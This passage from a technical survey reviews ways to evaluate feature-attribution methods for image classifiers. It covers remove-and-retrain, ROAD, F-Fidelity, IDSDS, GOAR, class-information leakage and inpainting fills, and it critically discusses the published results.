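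| CIFAR-10 | Remove top 90% | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep top 10% | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL-10 | Remove top 90% | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL-10 | Keep top 10% | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

Every attribution method did worse than random with removal, as Hooker and colleagues had found. With keeping, they all did better than random, and Integrated Gradients came first each time, although its lead on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

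Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels, but dismissed the test because the accuracies fell in a narrow range. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to distinguish better between attribution methods only because the comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which the Sign issue does not affect.

To reduce computation, Cai and colleagues also replaced full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues to train the original network for a short time. In the version that needs the least computation, they adjust only the last layer, using a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster. This version also partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different network, because only the last layer changes.

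The argument for the new test is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to do best, on theoretical grounds, and took its success as a sign that the test works. But the test fills removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which probably gives that method an advantage. They defend the shared baseline by arguing that scores computed against one reference point should be tested against the same one. That reasoning is sound for judging Integrated Gradients alone, but the shared baseline makes the comparison with SmoothGrad less informative, since SmoothGrad has no baseline.

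The new test does not always favour Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined it with a test that removes the features with the largest scores of either sign, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. Integrated Gradients scored 21.50 on ResNet-50 but only 3.31 on the transformer SwinT, where its curves were almost the same as random ones. They attribute this to weaknesses of Integrated Gradients. For example, it gives both features of $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ a score of 0 at the point $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, although changing either feature changes the output. This explanation may be right, but they blamed a similar failure under ROAR on the test, and without independent evidence a bad score could be the fault of either the attribution method or the test.

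### Training once on random masks

In all the tests so far, each attribution method needs its own new networks. Training one network on images with random parts removed and using it to test every method takes much less compute. The removed parts then do not depend on the class or on any attribution, so the network cannot learn to predict the class from the shape of the mask.

Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S on images with a random 50 per cent of the patches removed. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. As more patches were removed in testing, the retrained ResNet kept its original predictions for much longer than the standard one, while retraining changed the transformer's behaviour little.

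Retraining also fixed the ResNet's top-K test, in which LIME's explanation of the network now beat the three alternatives. The transformer's results barely changed, so Jain and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary for transformers when tokens can be dropped.

The paper describes ROAR as if it also removed random pixels during training, but ROAR removes the pixels that each attribution ranks highest. The paper's experiment is therefore evidence for training on random masks and provides little evidence about ROAR. Training on random masks also leaves a mismatch between training and testing. The ResNet learned to handle scattered holes that cover half the image, but a test may remove one solid block or almost everything.

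The same idea exists for text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a language model on texts with hidden words and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets.

### F-Fidelity: limiting how much the test removes

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, deal with part of this mismatch by never removing more in the test than in training. Their procedure has four steps:

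1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on images from which a random share of the features, up to a limit $\beta$, has disappeared.
2. Use the attribution of the original classifier to select the $s$ highest-ranked features.
3. Remove a random part of these features, classify the image with the fine-tuned copy, and repeat with new random draws.
4. Average the loss of accuracy over the draws and images.

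If the image has $n$ features and the researcher wants to remove a share $\alpha$ of the selected ones, the number removed is

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

For example, suppose the image has 200 patches and $\beta$ is 0.1. If a researcher selects the top 100 patches and wants to remove half of them, the limit reduces the number removed from 50 to 20. A second version of the test removes features from outside the selection in the same way, and in that version a smaller loss of accuracy is better.

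The limit also helps researchers estimate how many features matter. Suppose that 20 patches matter equally, the others do not matter, and the test removes 10 patches at random from those the researcher selects. If the researcher selects the top 20, all 10 removed patches matter. If the researcher selects the top 40, on average only five do, so accuracy falls less. The selection size at which the loss of accuracy peaks therefore indicates the number of features that matter. Zheng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the ideal case where the attribution ranks the features correctly and the fine-tuned copy handles the missing ones perfectly.

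They checked the procedure by replacing part of an attribution method's output with noise, at six levels from 0 to 100 per cent. A good test should rate the noisier versions lower. The table shows the rank correlation between the noise level and the test's rating when the top features are removed. A perfect test scores −1, and a test that rates the noisiest explanations highest scores +1.

| Dataset and method | Plain removal | ROAR | Random removal only | F-Fidelity |
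|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. This may be because Grad-CAM's masks are compact and noise breaks them into scattered holes, which can damage recognition more than one connected hole of the same area. F-Fidelity did best here but was still far from perfect, perhaps because random draws from a compact region also lie close together.

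The column for random removal shows how much fine-tuning contributes, because this older test also removes a random part of the selected features but uses the original classifier. It scored perfectly in three of the four cases, so fine-tuning made a visible difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning may matter more for other kinds of data. On boiler sensor readings, random removal scored 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86 in the version that removes low-ranked features, where +1 is perfect.

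Zheng and colleagues suggest removing random features before fine-tuning a network, to see how quickly its accuracy falls. If accuracy hardly falls, a plain removal test is probably good enough.

### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match training and testing exactly by removing only one patch at a time. They divide each image into 16 patches and record how far the logit of the correct class drops when each patch is removed. They then sum the attribution scores within each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the drops. The average correlation over all images is the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS).

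Suppose that removing the snout, ears, paw and sleeve from the dog photograph lowers the "dog" logit by 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that an attribution ranks them snout, paw, ears, sleeve. The ranks of the ears and paw are each off by one, so the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6(0^2+1^2+1^2+0^2)}{4(4^2-1)} = 0.8$$

Before the test, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on a mixture of images, half intact and half missing one random patch. The test compares the intact image with each of its 16 altered versions, so it has the same mixture as the training if we count the intact image once per comparison. They use one fine-tuned network for every attribution method, and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

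They also checked how much the fine-tuned network differed from the original. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on intact images slightly, from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent. When they removed the patch whose removal did the most harm, it raised accuracy from 41.94 to 53.97 per cent. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Similar outputs do not prove that the two networks use the same evidence, but they are better support for treating the fine-tuned network as a substitute for the original than Hooker and colleagues could offer for networks trained from scratch.

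Fine-tuning changed which method came first on ResNet-50:

| Method | Original network | Fine-tuned network (IDSDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.168 | 0.075 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on the original network, but its score fell by almost a third after fine-tuning, and Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline took first place. The rest of the ranking changed less, and the rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89. The test replaced removed features with zeros, but Integrated Gradients did worse with a zero baseline than with a noise baseline, so a match between the baseline and the fill value does not explain its first place.

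SmoothGrad-Squared did poorly under IDSDS, although it was among the best methods under ROAR, probably in large part because squaring removes the sign of the scores. Removing a patch that counts against "dog" raises the "dog" logit, so a method needs negative scores to rank such a patch correctly. Taking absolute values, which also removes the sign, lowered the best-scoring method's result from 0.255 to 0.125. Unlike ROAR, which rewards methods that find pixels useful for any class, IDSDS rewards methods that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

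The ranking of methods also depended little on the fill. Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with random pixels and with a blur, and the new rankings correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking for zeros. This is encouraging because Picard and colleagues saw Deletion rankings change greatly with the fill, but they tested 11 fills and removed far more of each image. Removing one of 16 patches may be too small a change for the fill to matter much.

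The test gains this stability by leaving out combinations of features. If a classifier can recognise a dog from either the snout or the ears, removing just one has little effect, so both appear unimportant and an attribution that marks both as important gets a low score. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that every explanation simplifies the classifier and that no single degree of simplification is correct. Their score can show whether an attribution predicts the effect of losing one region, but detecting a backup cue requires removing several regions together.

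## Can the shape of the removed region reveal the class?

Retraining teaches a classifier to recognise the fill, so it can also detect the fill's outline. Suppose an attribution method removes the whole animal from every training photograph. The dog photographs then contain dog-shaped holes and the bird photographs bird-shaped ones, and a new network can learn to classify the photographs by the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this effect class information leakage.

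Leakage is a different problem from missingness bias, which makes a fixed classifier's accuracy fall too far. Leakage usually keeps a retrained classifier's accuracy too high, so in ROAR it makes good attribution methods score poorly.

### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues use mutual information to analyse the problem. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If there are two equally likely classes, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. The mutual information between image and class then ranges from 0 bits, when the image provides no information about the class, to 1 bit, when the image fully determines it.

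Mutual information limits how accurate any classifier can be. With two equally likely classes, the best possible accuracy is 50 per cent at 0 bits, between 75 and about 89 per cent at 0.5 bits, and 100 per cent at 1 bit. The accuracy of a well-trained network is therefore a reasonable stand-in for mutual information, which is very hard to compute for images.

Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $\tilde{x}$ the altered image. There are two ways to add up what the image and the mask together reveal about the class. One can start with the image and add whatever the mask contributes, or start with the mask and add whatever the image contributes. Setting the two sums equal and rearranging gives

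$$\underbrace{I(\tilde{x};C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;\tilde{x}\,|\,M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\,|\,\tilde{x})}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The evaluation outcome is all the information about the class that a retrained network could learn from the altered image, so it determines the ROAR score. Feature information is what the altered image adds once the mask is known. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

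With a constant fill, the mitigator is practically zero. Anyone can reconstruct the mask by marking every pixel that has exactly the fill's colour, so the mask adds no information to the altered image. With nothing to offset it, all the mask information counts towards the retrained network's accuracy.

### Left or right?

Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Suppose that both are equally likely and that the background holds no clue. A good attribution ranks the object's side first, so the test covers that half of the image. The mask then gives away the answer, which makes the mask information 1 bit. The result depends on the fill:

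| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Background that hides the mask perfectly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

If the removed pixels are replaced with grey, a retrained network learns that a grey left half means the class is "left". It classifies every image correctly although no useful pixels remain, so the attribution gets the worst possible ROAR score. If the removed pixels are replaced with the perfect background instead, the network can only guess, and the attribution gets the best possible score.

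The error reverses when the least relevant pixels are removed first, because high accuracy then improves an attribution's score. Rong and colleagues imagine a method that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The method gives no information about what the classifier used, but it gets a perfect score because a retrained network can identify the class from the position of the fill.

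Even the best fill cannot always hide the mask, because if the remaining pixels and the mask both depend on the class, each gives some information about the other. The only complete safeguard is a mask that is independent of the class. Hesse and colleagues use this fact to prove that their fine-tuning on random patches cannot leak, since the mask information is then zero whatever the fill. They warn that cutting out regions along object outlines could reintroduce the leak.

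### How much do real masks give away?

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks. Each mask showed which pixels an attribution method would remove, but not their colours. They tested eight methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the masks alone gave almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for full images.

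They also tested whether the mask can be detected in an altered image, using a small network with three convolutional layers to label each pixel as original or filled. With a constant fill, the network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

These two results show that the information is available to a retrained network, but not that the network uses it. If the mask and the remaining pixels both identify a dog, the network may rely on either. A better estimate comes from changing the fill and keeping the masks the same. The following accuracies are for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, removing the most relevant pixels first. The second fill is the one Rong and colleagues designed to hide the mask:

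| Test | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fill, retrained | 74.94 | 74.95 | 65.18 |
| Mask-hiding fill, retrained | 69.72 | 67.52 | 60.37 |
| Constant fill, original network | 44.06 | 14.67 | 10.90 |
| Mask-hiding fill, original network | 67.66 | 45.63 | 24.55 |

With the constant fill, the retrained network was as accurate with half the pixels missing as with a tenth missing. Hiding the mask lowered its accuracy by about 5 to 7 percentage points. That is enough to reorder methods whose curves lie close together, but the network kept most of its accuracy, so it must also have used what remained of the picture.

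### When one pixel spells out the answer

A method can leak far more information about the class if it learns to choose its own masks. L2X trains two networks together, one that selects pixels and one that classifies the image from the selection. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, limited L2X to one pixel per handwritten digit, and its accuracy was still 96.0 per cent. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits. The first network had identified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

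Jethani and colleagues detect such codes with EVAL-X, which trains one evaluator on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. The evaluator never sees the selections during training, so it cannot learn the code. Its accuracy on L2X's single pixels was 11.4 per cent, close to guessing. ROAR would not detect the code, because it trains its networks on the masks that contain it.

An explanation can also leave out a feature that matters while using it to choose which other features to highlight. In a medical example from the same paper, a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. An explanation might highlight the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, but never the troponin result that determined the choice.

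Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that ROAR can give such an explanation a perfect score. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent coin flips. The label agrees with $a$ 90 per cent of the time if $c = 1$, and with $b$ 90 per cent of the time if $c = 0$. An explanation that selects $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$ never selects $c$. Once ROAR has removed the selected feature, the other two carry no information about the label, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the best possible result. Someone who saw only the value of $a$ would expect it to match the label 70 per cent of the time. Knowing that the explanation selected $a$ raises this to 90 per cent, because the selection reveals that $c = 1$.

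Puli and colleagues call an explanation "encoding" if its choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the features' values give. They prove that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. However, when explanations must be short, as they usually must, an encoding explanation can still score higher than a non-encoding one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily this happens with film reviews by choosing words according to how strongly they were associated with the label the model had predicted, without otherwise consulting the model. These selections scored well on EVAL-X at every length from 10 to 100 tokens. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, builds on a direct measure of how much the selection reveals about the label.

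Label information can leak into an explanation before anyone removes a feature. Many methods explain one class at a time, so a researcher who chooses the true class lets the label affect how the features are ranked. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, imagine a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". Leaving out "denies" might raise a patient's predicted chance of readmission from 55 to 80 per cent. If the patient was readmitted, a method that explains the true class will rank that word low. On three clinical datasets, many methods' top features predicted the label better than all the features together. Explaining the predicted class instead prevents this on average, though the explanation may still make that class look too certain.

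### A fill made from the neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues' solution for images is ROAD, whose fill is meant to be hard to spot. They assume that a missing pixel resembles its neighbours, which is a good approximation on CIFAR-10, where adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

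Direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones, and the eight weights add up to 1. If some neighbours are also missing, the computer has to solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. This is quick even for large holes because each equation involves at most nine pixels.

Suppose that two pixels side by side are missing from a sharp vertical edge, where everything on the left has a brightness of 0.2 and everything on the right 0.8. If $u$ is the missing pixel on the left and $v$ the one on the right, the equations are

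$$u = 0.267 + \tfrac{v}{6}, \qquad v = 0.567 + \tfrac{u}{6}$$

and the solution is about $u = 0.37$ and $v = 0.63$. The fill blends in, but it also brings back a softened version of the edge. ROAD therefore removes less information than a grey patch does, particularly when the missing pixels are scattered.

The last step adds a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, a network could learn to recognise filled pixels because each would be the exact weighted average of its neighbours. The small network that had easily found the constant fill did much worse at finding this noisy fill.

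### More consistent rankings, on one dataset

Rong and colleagues judged the fill mainly by whether different versions of the test agreed. With a constant fill and retraining, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last of four related methods in MoRF order and first in LeRF order. Leakage would produce this pattern, because this method's masks revealed the most about the class. With ROAD's fill, it ranked first in both orders, and the other three methods also had the same rank in both.

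The table shows the rank correlations for all eight methods. The researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, ROAD's fill | Food-101, constant | Food-101, ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
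| Retrained and not, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for ROAD. With its fill, retraining hardly changes the ranking on either dataset, so Rong and colleagues skip retraining. Testing Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, against 3,903 seconds with ROAR. However, the accuracies still differ. With half the pixels removed, the earlier table shows 67.52 per cent for the retrained network and 45.63 per cent for the original one, so the fill still disturbs a network that was not trained on it.

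The agreement between MoRF and LeRF is less secure. ROAD does not retrain, and on Food-101 the correlation between its two orders was −0.03, worse than with a constant fill. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves on this dataset lie so close together that small differences can change the ranking. They also tried a fill from a generative network, which hid the mask even better than ROAD's fill. With it, the correlation between MoRF and LeRF on CIFAR-10 was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. If leakage were the main cause of the disagreement, this fill should have produced the most agreement.

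A test can be consistent without being correct. For example, a test that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would give the same ranking in both removal orders. A good test may rank methods differently in the two orders, because one method may be better at finding decisive pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

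Researchers still use ROAD to guard against leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, reports that its method had the largest gap between LeRF and MoRF on three ImageNet classifiers.

### A preference for blurry maps

The mask's shape still matters when the mask is hidden. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found that blurring the heat maps can improve most attribution methods' scores. They smoothed each map with a Gaussian filter, or replaced each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3-by-3 square, without using the photograph or the network.

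Their argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A blurred heat map therefore cannot contain more information about the network than the original map. If it scores better, the improvement must have another cause.

Song and colleagues compared blurred and original maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds). They used nine kinds of map, including random scores and an edge filter, and removed 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels, which made 81 comparisons for each filter under each test. The Gaussian filter improved the score in 76 comparisons under ROAR and 78 under ROAD, and the other filter improved it in 74 and 76. Grad-CAM was the main exception under ROAR, probably because its maps are so coarse that blurring hardly changes them.

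This alone does not show that the tests are wrong, because the theorem limits how much information a map contains, while the test depends on how the map ranks the pixels. A noisy heat map may contain the right answer in a form that is hard to use. Averaging neighbouring scores may then produce a better ranking without adding information, just as removing the grain from a photograph may make it look more like the scene.

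A simpler experiment avoids this objection by using masks that contain no information about the network at all. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained a network on the bird photographs:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
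| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

ROAR scores the rectangle as a much better attribution because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a retrained network can work out most of what a scattered pixel showed, while a rectangle can hide a whole bird. The original classifiers in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments, by contrast, performed worse with scattered patches removed than with a single block removed. Retraining therefore changes the test from one that tends to penalise compact masks to one that favours them.

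Among the real attribution methods, the blurrier ones also did better. Song and colleagues measured blurriness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for a smooth map. Depending on the dataset and the share removed, total variation accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. The rectangle experiment makes it unwise to assume that blurrier methods did better because they are more faithful, though they might be. The researchers recommend reporting total variation alongside the scores. It would also help to compare each method with equally blurry random maps, since scattered random pixels are too weak a baseline for a method like Grad-CAM.

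### Shifting the image instead of cutting holes in it

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, use no mask. They object that ROAR and ROAD change pixels one at a time and remove each one completely. As long as one informative pixel remains, a retrained network may still tell the classes apart, so the order in which the informative pixels are removed makes little difference.

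GOAR treats the attribution as a direction in which to move the image:

1. Subtract a multiple of the attribution map from every image, so that all the pixels change a little.
2. Add a small amount of noise and let a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, clean up the result.
3. Retrain the classifier on the altered images.
4. Repeat with larger shifts and count every image that has been misclassified at least once.

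The cumulative count in step 4 is necessary because an image that becomes unrecognisable after a small shift can become recognisable again after a larger one.

Park and colleagues tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They mixed the correct attribution with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR gave the noisier versions lower scores, but ROAR and ROAD scores did not distinguish between them. This is because, at the variance they used, 0.3, a single feature is enough to classify about 97 per cent of the examples correctly, so accuracy hardly falls until almost every feature is removed.

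They also checked the tests against known answers taken from the weights of simple models trained on tabular data. On a credit dataset, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how well each method identified the important features. ROAR's correlation was −0.63, so it tended to rank worse methods higher.

These results may make GOAR look better than it is, because the correct answer in both experiments is essentially the gradient. In the earlier linear model, $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ at the point $(3, 1)$, moving one unit against the gradient lowers the output by 2.24, while moving one unit against gradient times input lowers it by only 1.94. Moving against the gradient lowers a linear model's output faster than moving in any other direction. A test that moves images in a direction set by the attribution is therefore likely to favour gradient methods, and the gradient and SmoothGrad scored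 best on Park and colleagues' real datasets. Methods such as Integrated Gradients are meant to report how much each pixel contributed, not which direction to move the image. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank individual pixels.

GOAR can also leak class information. Without the diffusion model, every attribution method did worse than random on the image datasets, as under ROAR. The retrained networks had learned to recognise faint grid-like traces of the subtracted attribution maps, even though the images had no visible hole. The diffusion model removes most of these traces, but it may miss smooth, large-scale ones. It also adds three to four minutes to each pass through CIFAR-10, and GOAR still needs the retraining that ROAD avoids.

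## Do realistic fills work better than a constant?

A researcher can look for a fill that the classifier already handles well, instead of retraining the classifier to handle one. An obvious candidate is a fill that looks like an ordinary piece of a photograph.

### Two things a fill should do

Picard and colleagues propose that a fill should remove the information in the region it covers and keep the image close to the network's training images. They measure removal by how far the logits fall on average as the fill covers more of the image, because they reason that any evidence the network detects makes the logits larger. They measure closeness as they did in their analysis of Insertion, by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features.

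Suppose a network has only two internal features, and its three training images lie at (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 5). A filled photograph at (3, 0) counts as similar to the training images because it is only 1 unit from the nearest one, while a filled photograph at (8, 6) counts as unfamiliar because it is about 7.1 units away.

None of the existing fills did well on both criteria. The more a fill lowered the logits, the further it moved the images from the training data. Part of this trade-off may come from how Picard and colleagues measure removal. A black patch that disrupts the network can lower the logits even if it covers only background, and they would count that drop as removed information.

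A researcher who cannot satisfy both criteria can at least use two fills with different faults. *What Pixels Are Enough?*, for example, reports results with both ROAD's neighbour fill and a mean colour.

### Blur, noise and local colours

Covert and colleagues' strict definition of removal requires the output to stay the same whatever values the removed features had. Blur fails this test because the blurred patch is computed from the pixels it is supposed to hide. It erases fine detail such as fur but leaves large shapes such as mountains recognizable.

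Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence of a removed object remains after different fills. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outlined area in four ways and classified the results with the network Inception-v3. One fill came from an inpainter, a network that completes an image from its visible parts.

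| Fill over the bird | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (intact photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur left about three times as many birds recognisable as inpainting did. Agarwal and Nguyen also blurred 2,000 whole photographs, and the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32. If an Insertion test started from these images, much of the evidence would therefore already be present.

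The fill with the lowest accuracy in the table is not necessarily the best. A lake is legitimate evidence for a duck, so the network should keep some accuracy after the bird is removed, but nobody knows how much. Noise leaves the bird's outline visible, as grey does, yet it lowers accuracy further. This may be because noise disrupts how the network processes the rest of the photograph.

Filling a patch with noise creates edges throughout it, whereas a constant fill creates them only along its border. The simple filter from earlier, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, gives 0 everywhere inside a grey patch. If the fill is a row of random values such as 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the filter gives −0.7, 0.5 and −0.6.

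Another option is to paint each superpixel in its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this with six single colours and with a random colour for each superpixel. The average colours hid the least from the classifier, and even less when the image was divided into more superpixels. Small superpixels are already nearly uniform, so averaging them changes little. This fill also fails Covert and colleagues' definition, because each average depends on the removed pixels.

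### Painting the object out

An inpainter meets that definition because it receives only the visible pixels and the mask. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used one to build FIDO, an attribution method. FIDO learns a drop-out probability for each pixel by searching for a small region that preserves the classifier's score when the inpainter fills in the rest.

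One study compared fills by removing random pixels from 1,000 images, assuming that random removal should leave the object recognisable. Fills from two generative models kept the probability of the correct class higher than the mean colour, blur or noise did. This shows that generated fills disrupt the network less, but a generative model would also score well if it simply redrew the object.

They then ran a removal test on 1,533 images that the classifier had recognised, using the inpainter to replace the removed pixels. FIDO needed fewer pixels than its competitors to lower the classifier's score by a given share. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have benefited from using the same inpainter as the test. However, versions of FIDO that used other generative fills also beat those that used a mean colour, blur or noise.

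Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter to three existing methods, including occlusion and LIME. Their LIME results show that inpainting can reduce missingness bias. They took 500 of LIME's altered samples for each of 200 images and recorded the classifier's top prediction for each sample. With grey superpixels, about 20.5 per cent of the predictions fell into just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. With inpainted superpixels, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

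Occlusion improved for a similar reason. A grey square of 53 by 53 pixels placed outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while an inpainted square in the same places changed it by 0.04. Some of the remaining change is probably legitimate, since the background can be evidence too.

The attributions also scored better in a Deletion test that set pixels to zero:

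| Method | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Occlusion, inpainted | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| LIME, grey | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME, inpainted | 0.117 | 0.158 |

The inpainted versions won although the test did not use their fill, so a matching fill does not explain their success.

### When the inpainter gets it wrong

Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter could replace a bird with convincing background, but when they kept the bird and removed the background, it added feathers and beaks to the surroundings. A removal test in LeRF order requires this second kind of fill, because it usually removes the background first. A MoRF test has a similar problem near its end, when the inpainter must generate almost the whole picture from a few remaining pixels.

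Newer inpainters produce better pictures but are not always reliable. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested four of them on images for a seal detector and chose Stable Diffusion after people inspected the results. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and SDXL's quality varied. Human inspection is a sensible check for leftover seals, but a fill that looks realistic to a person may still contain traces that affect a detector.

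The study then measured how often the detector found no seals after an edit, and how far its highest confidence fell. It counted any confidence below 0.40 as zero. A fall from 0.45 to 0.39 therefore counts as 0.45, the same as a fall from 0.90 to 0.45, so the measure exaggerates small falls that cross the threshold.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also uses Stable Diffusion to score attribution methods. Picard and colleagues doubt that such scores can separate the inpainter's behaviour from the classifier's. In one of their examples, an attribution method selected scattered random pixels and another selected a structured region. A diffusion model restored nearly the same picture in both cases, so the two methods would receive almost identical Deletion scores.

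A better inpainter may make this problem worse. If an attribution removes only the dog's left eye, the inpainter can copy the right eye, and the "dog" probability hardly changes. Chang and colleagues expected their approach to improve along with generative models, which is reasonable for realism, but better models can also reconstruct what was removed more accurately.

### Averaging over many fills

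A single inpainted image is only one guess about what the removed region might have contained. Averaging the classifier's output over many guesses reduces the influence of any one of them. Let $x_S$ be the visible features and $f$ the classifier's output. The output for the incomplete image is then defined as

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f\big(x_S, \tilde{x}^{(j)}\big)$$

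where each $\tilde{x}^{(j)}$ is a plausible set of values for the missing features, drawn to fit the visible ones.

Suppose the dog's face is missing. In 70 per cent of plausible completions, the owner is holding a dog, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. In the other 30 per cent, the owner is holding a teddy bear, and the probability is 0.2. The average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A single draw gives either 0.9 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The standard deviation falls to 0.10 when averaging ten draws and to 0.03 when averaging 100.

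Inpainting can take a lot of computation. A Deletion test with 100 steps, 1,000 images and ten draws per step needs a million inpainted images. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so the test would take about 2.3 days for each attribution method.

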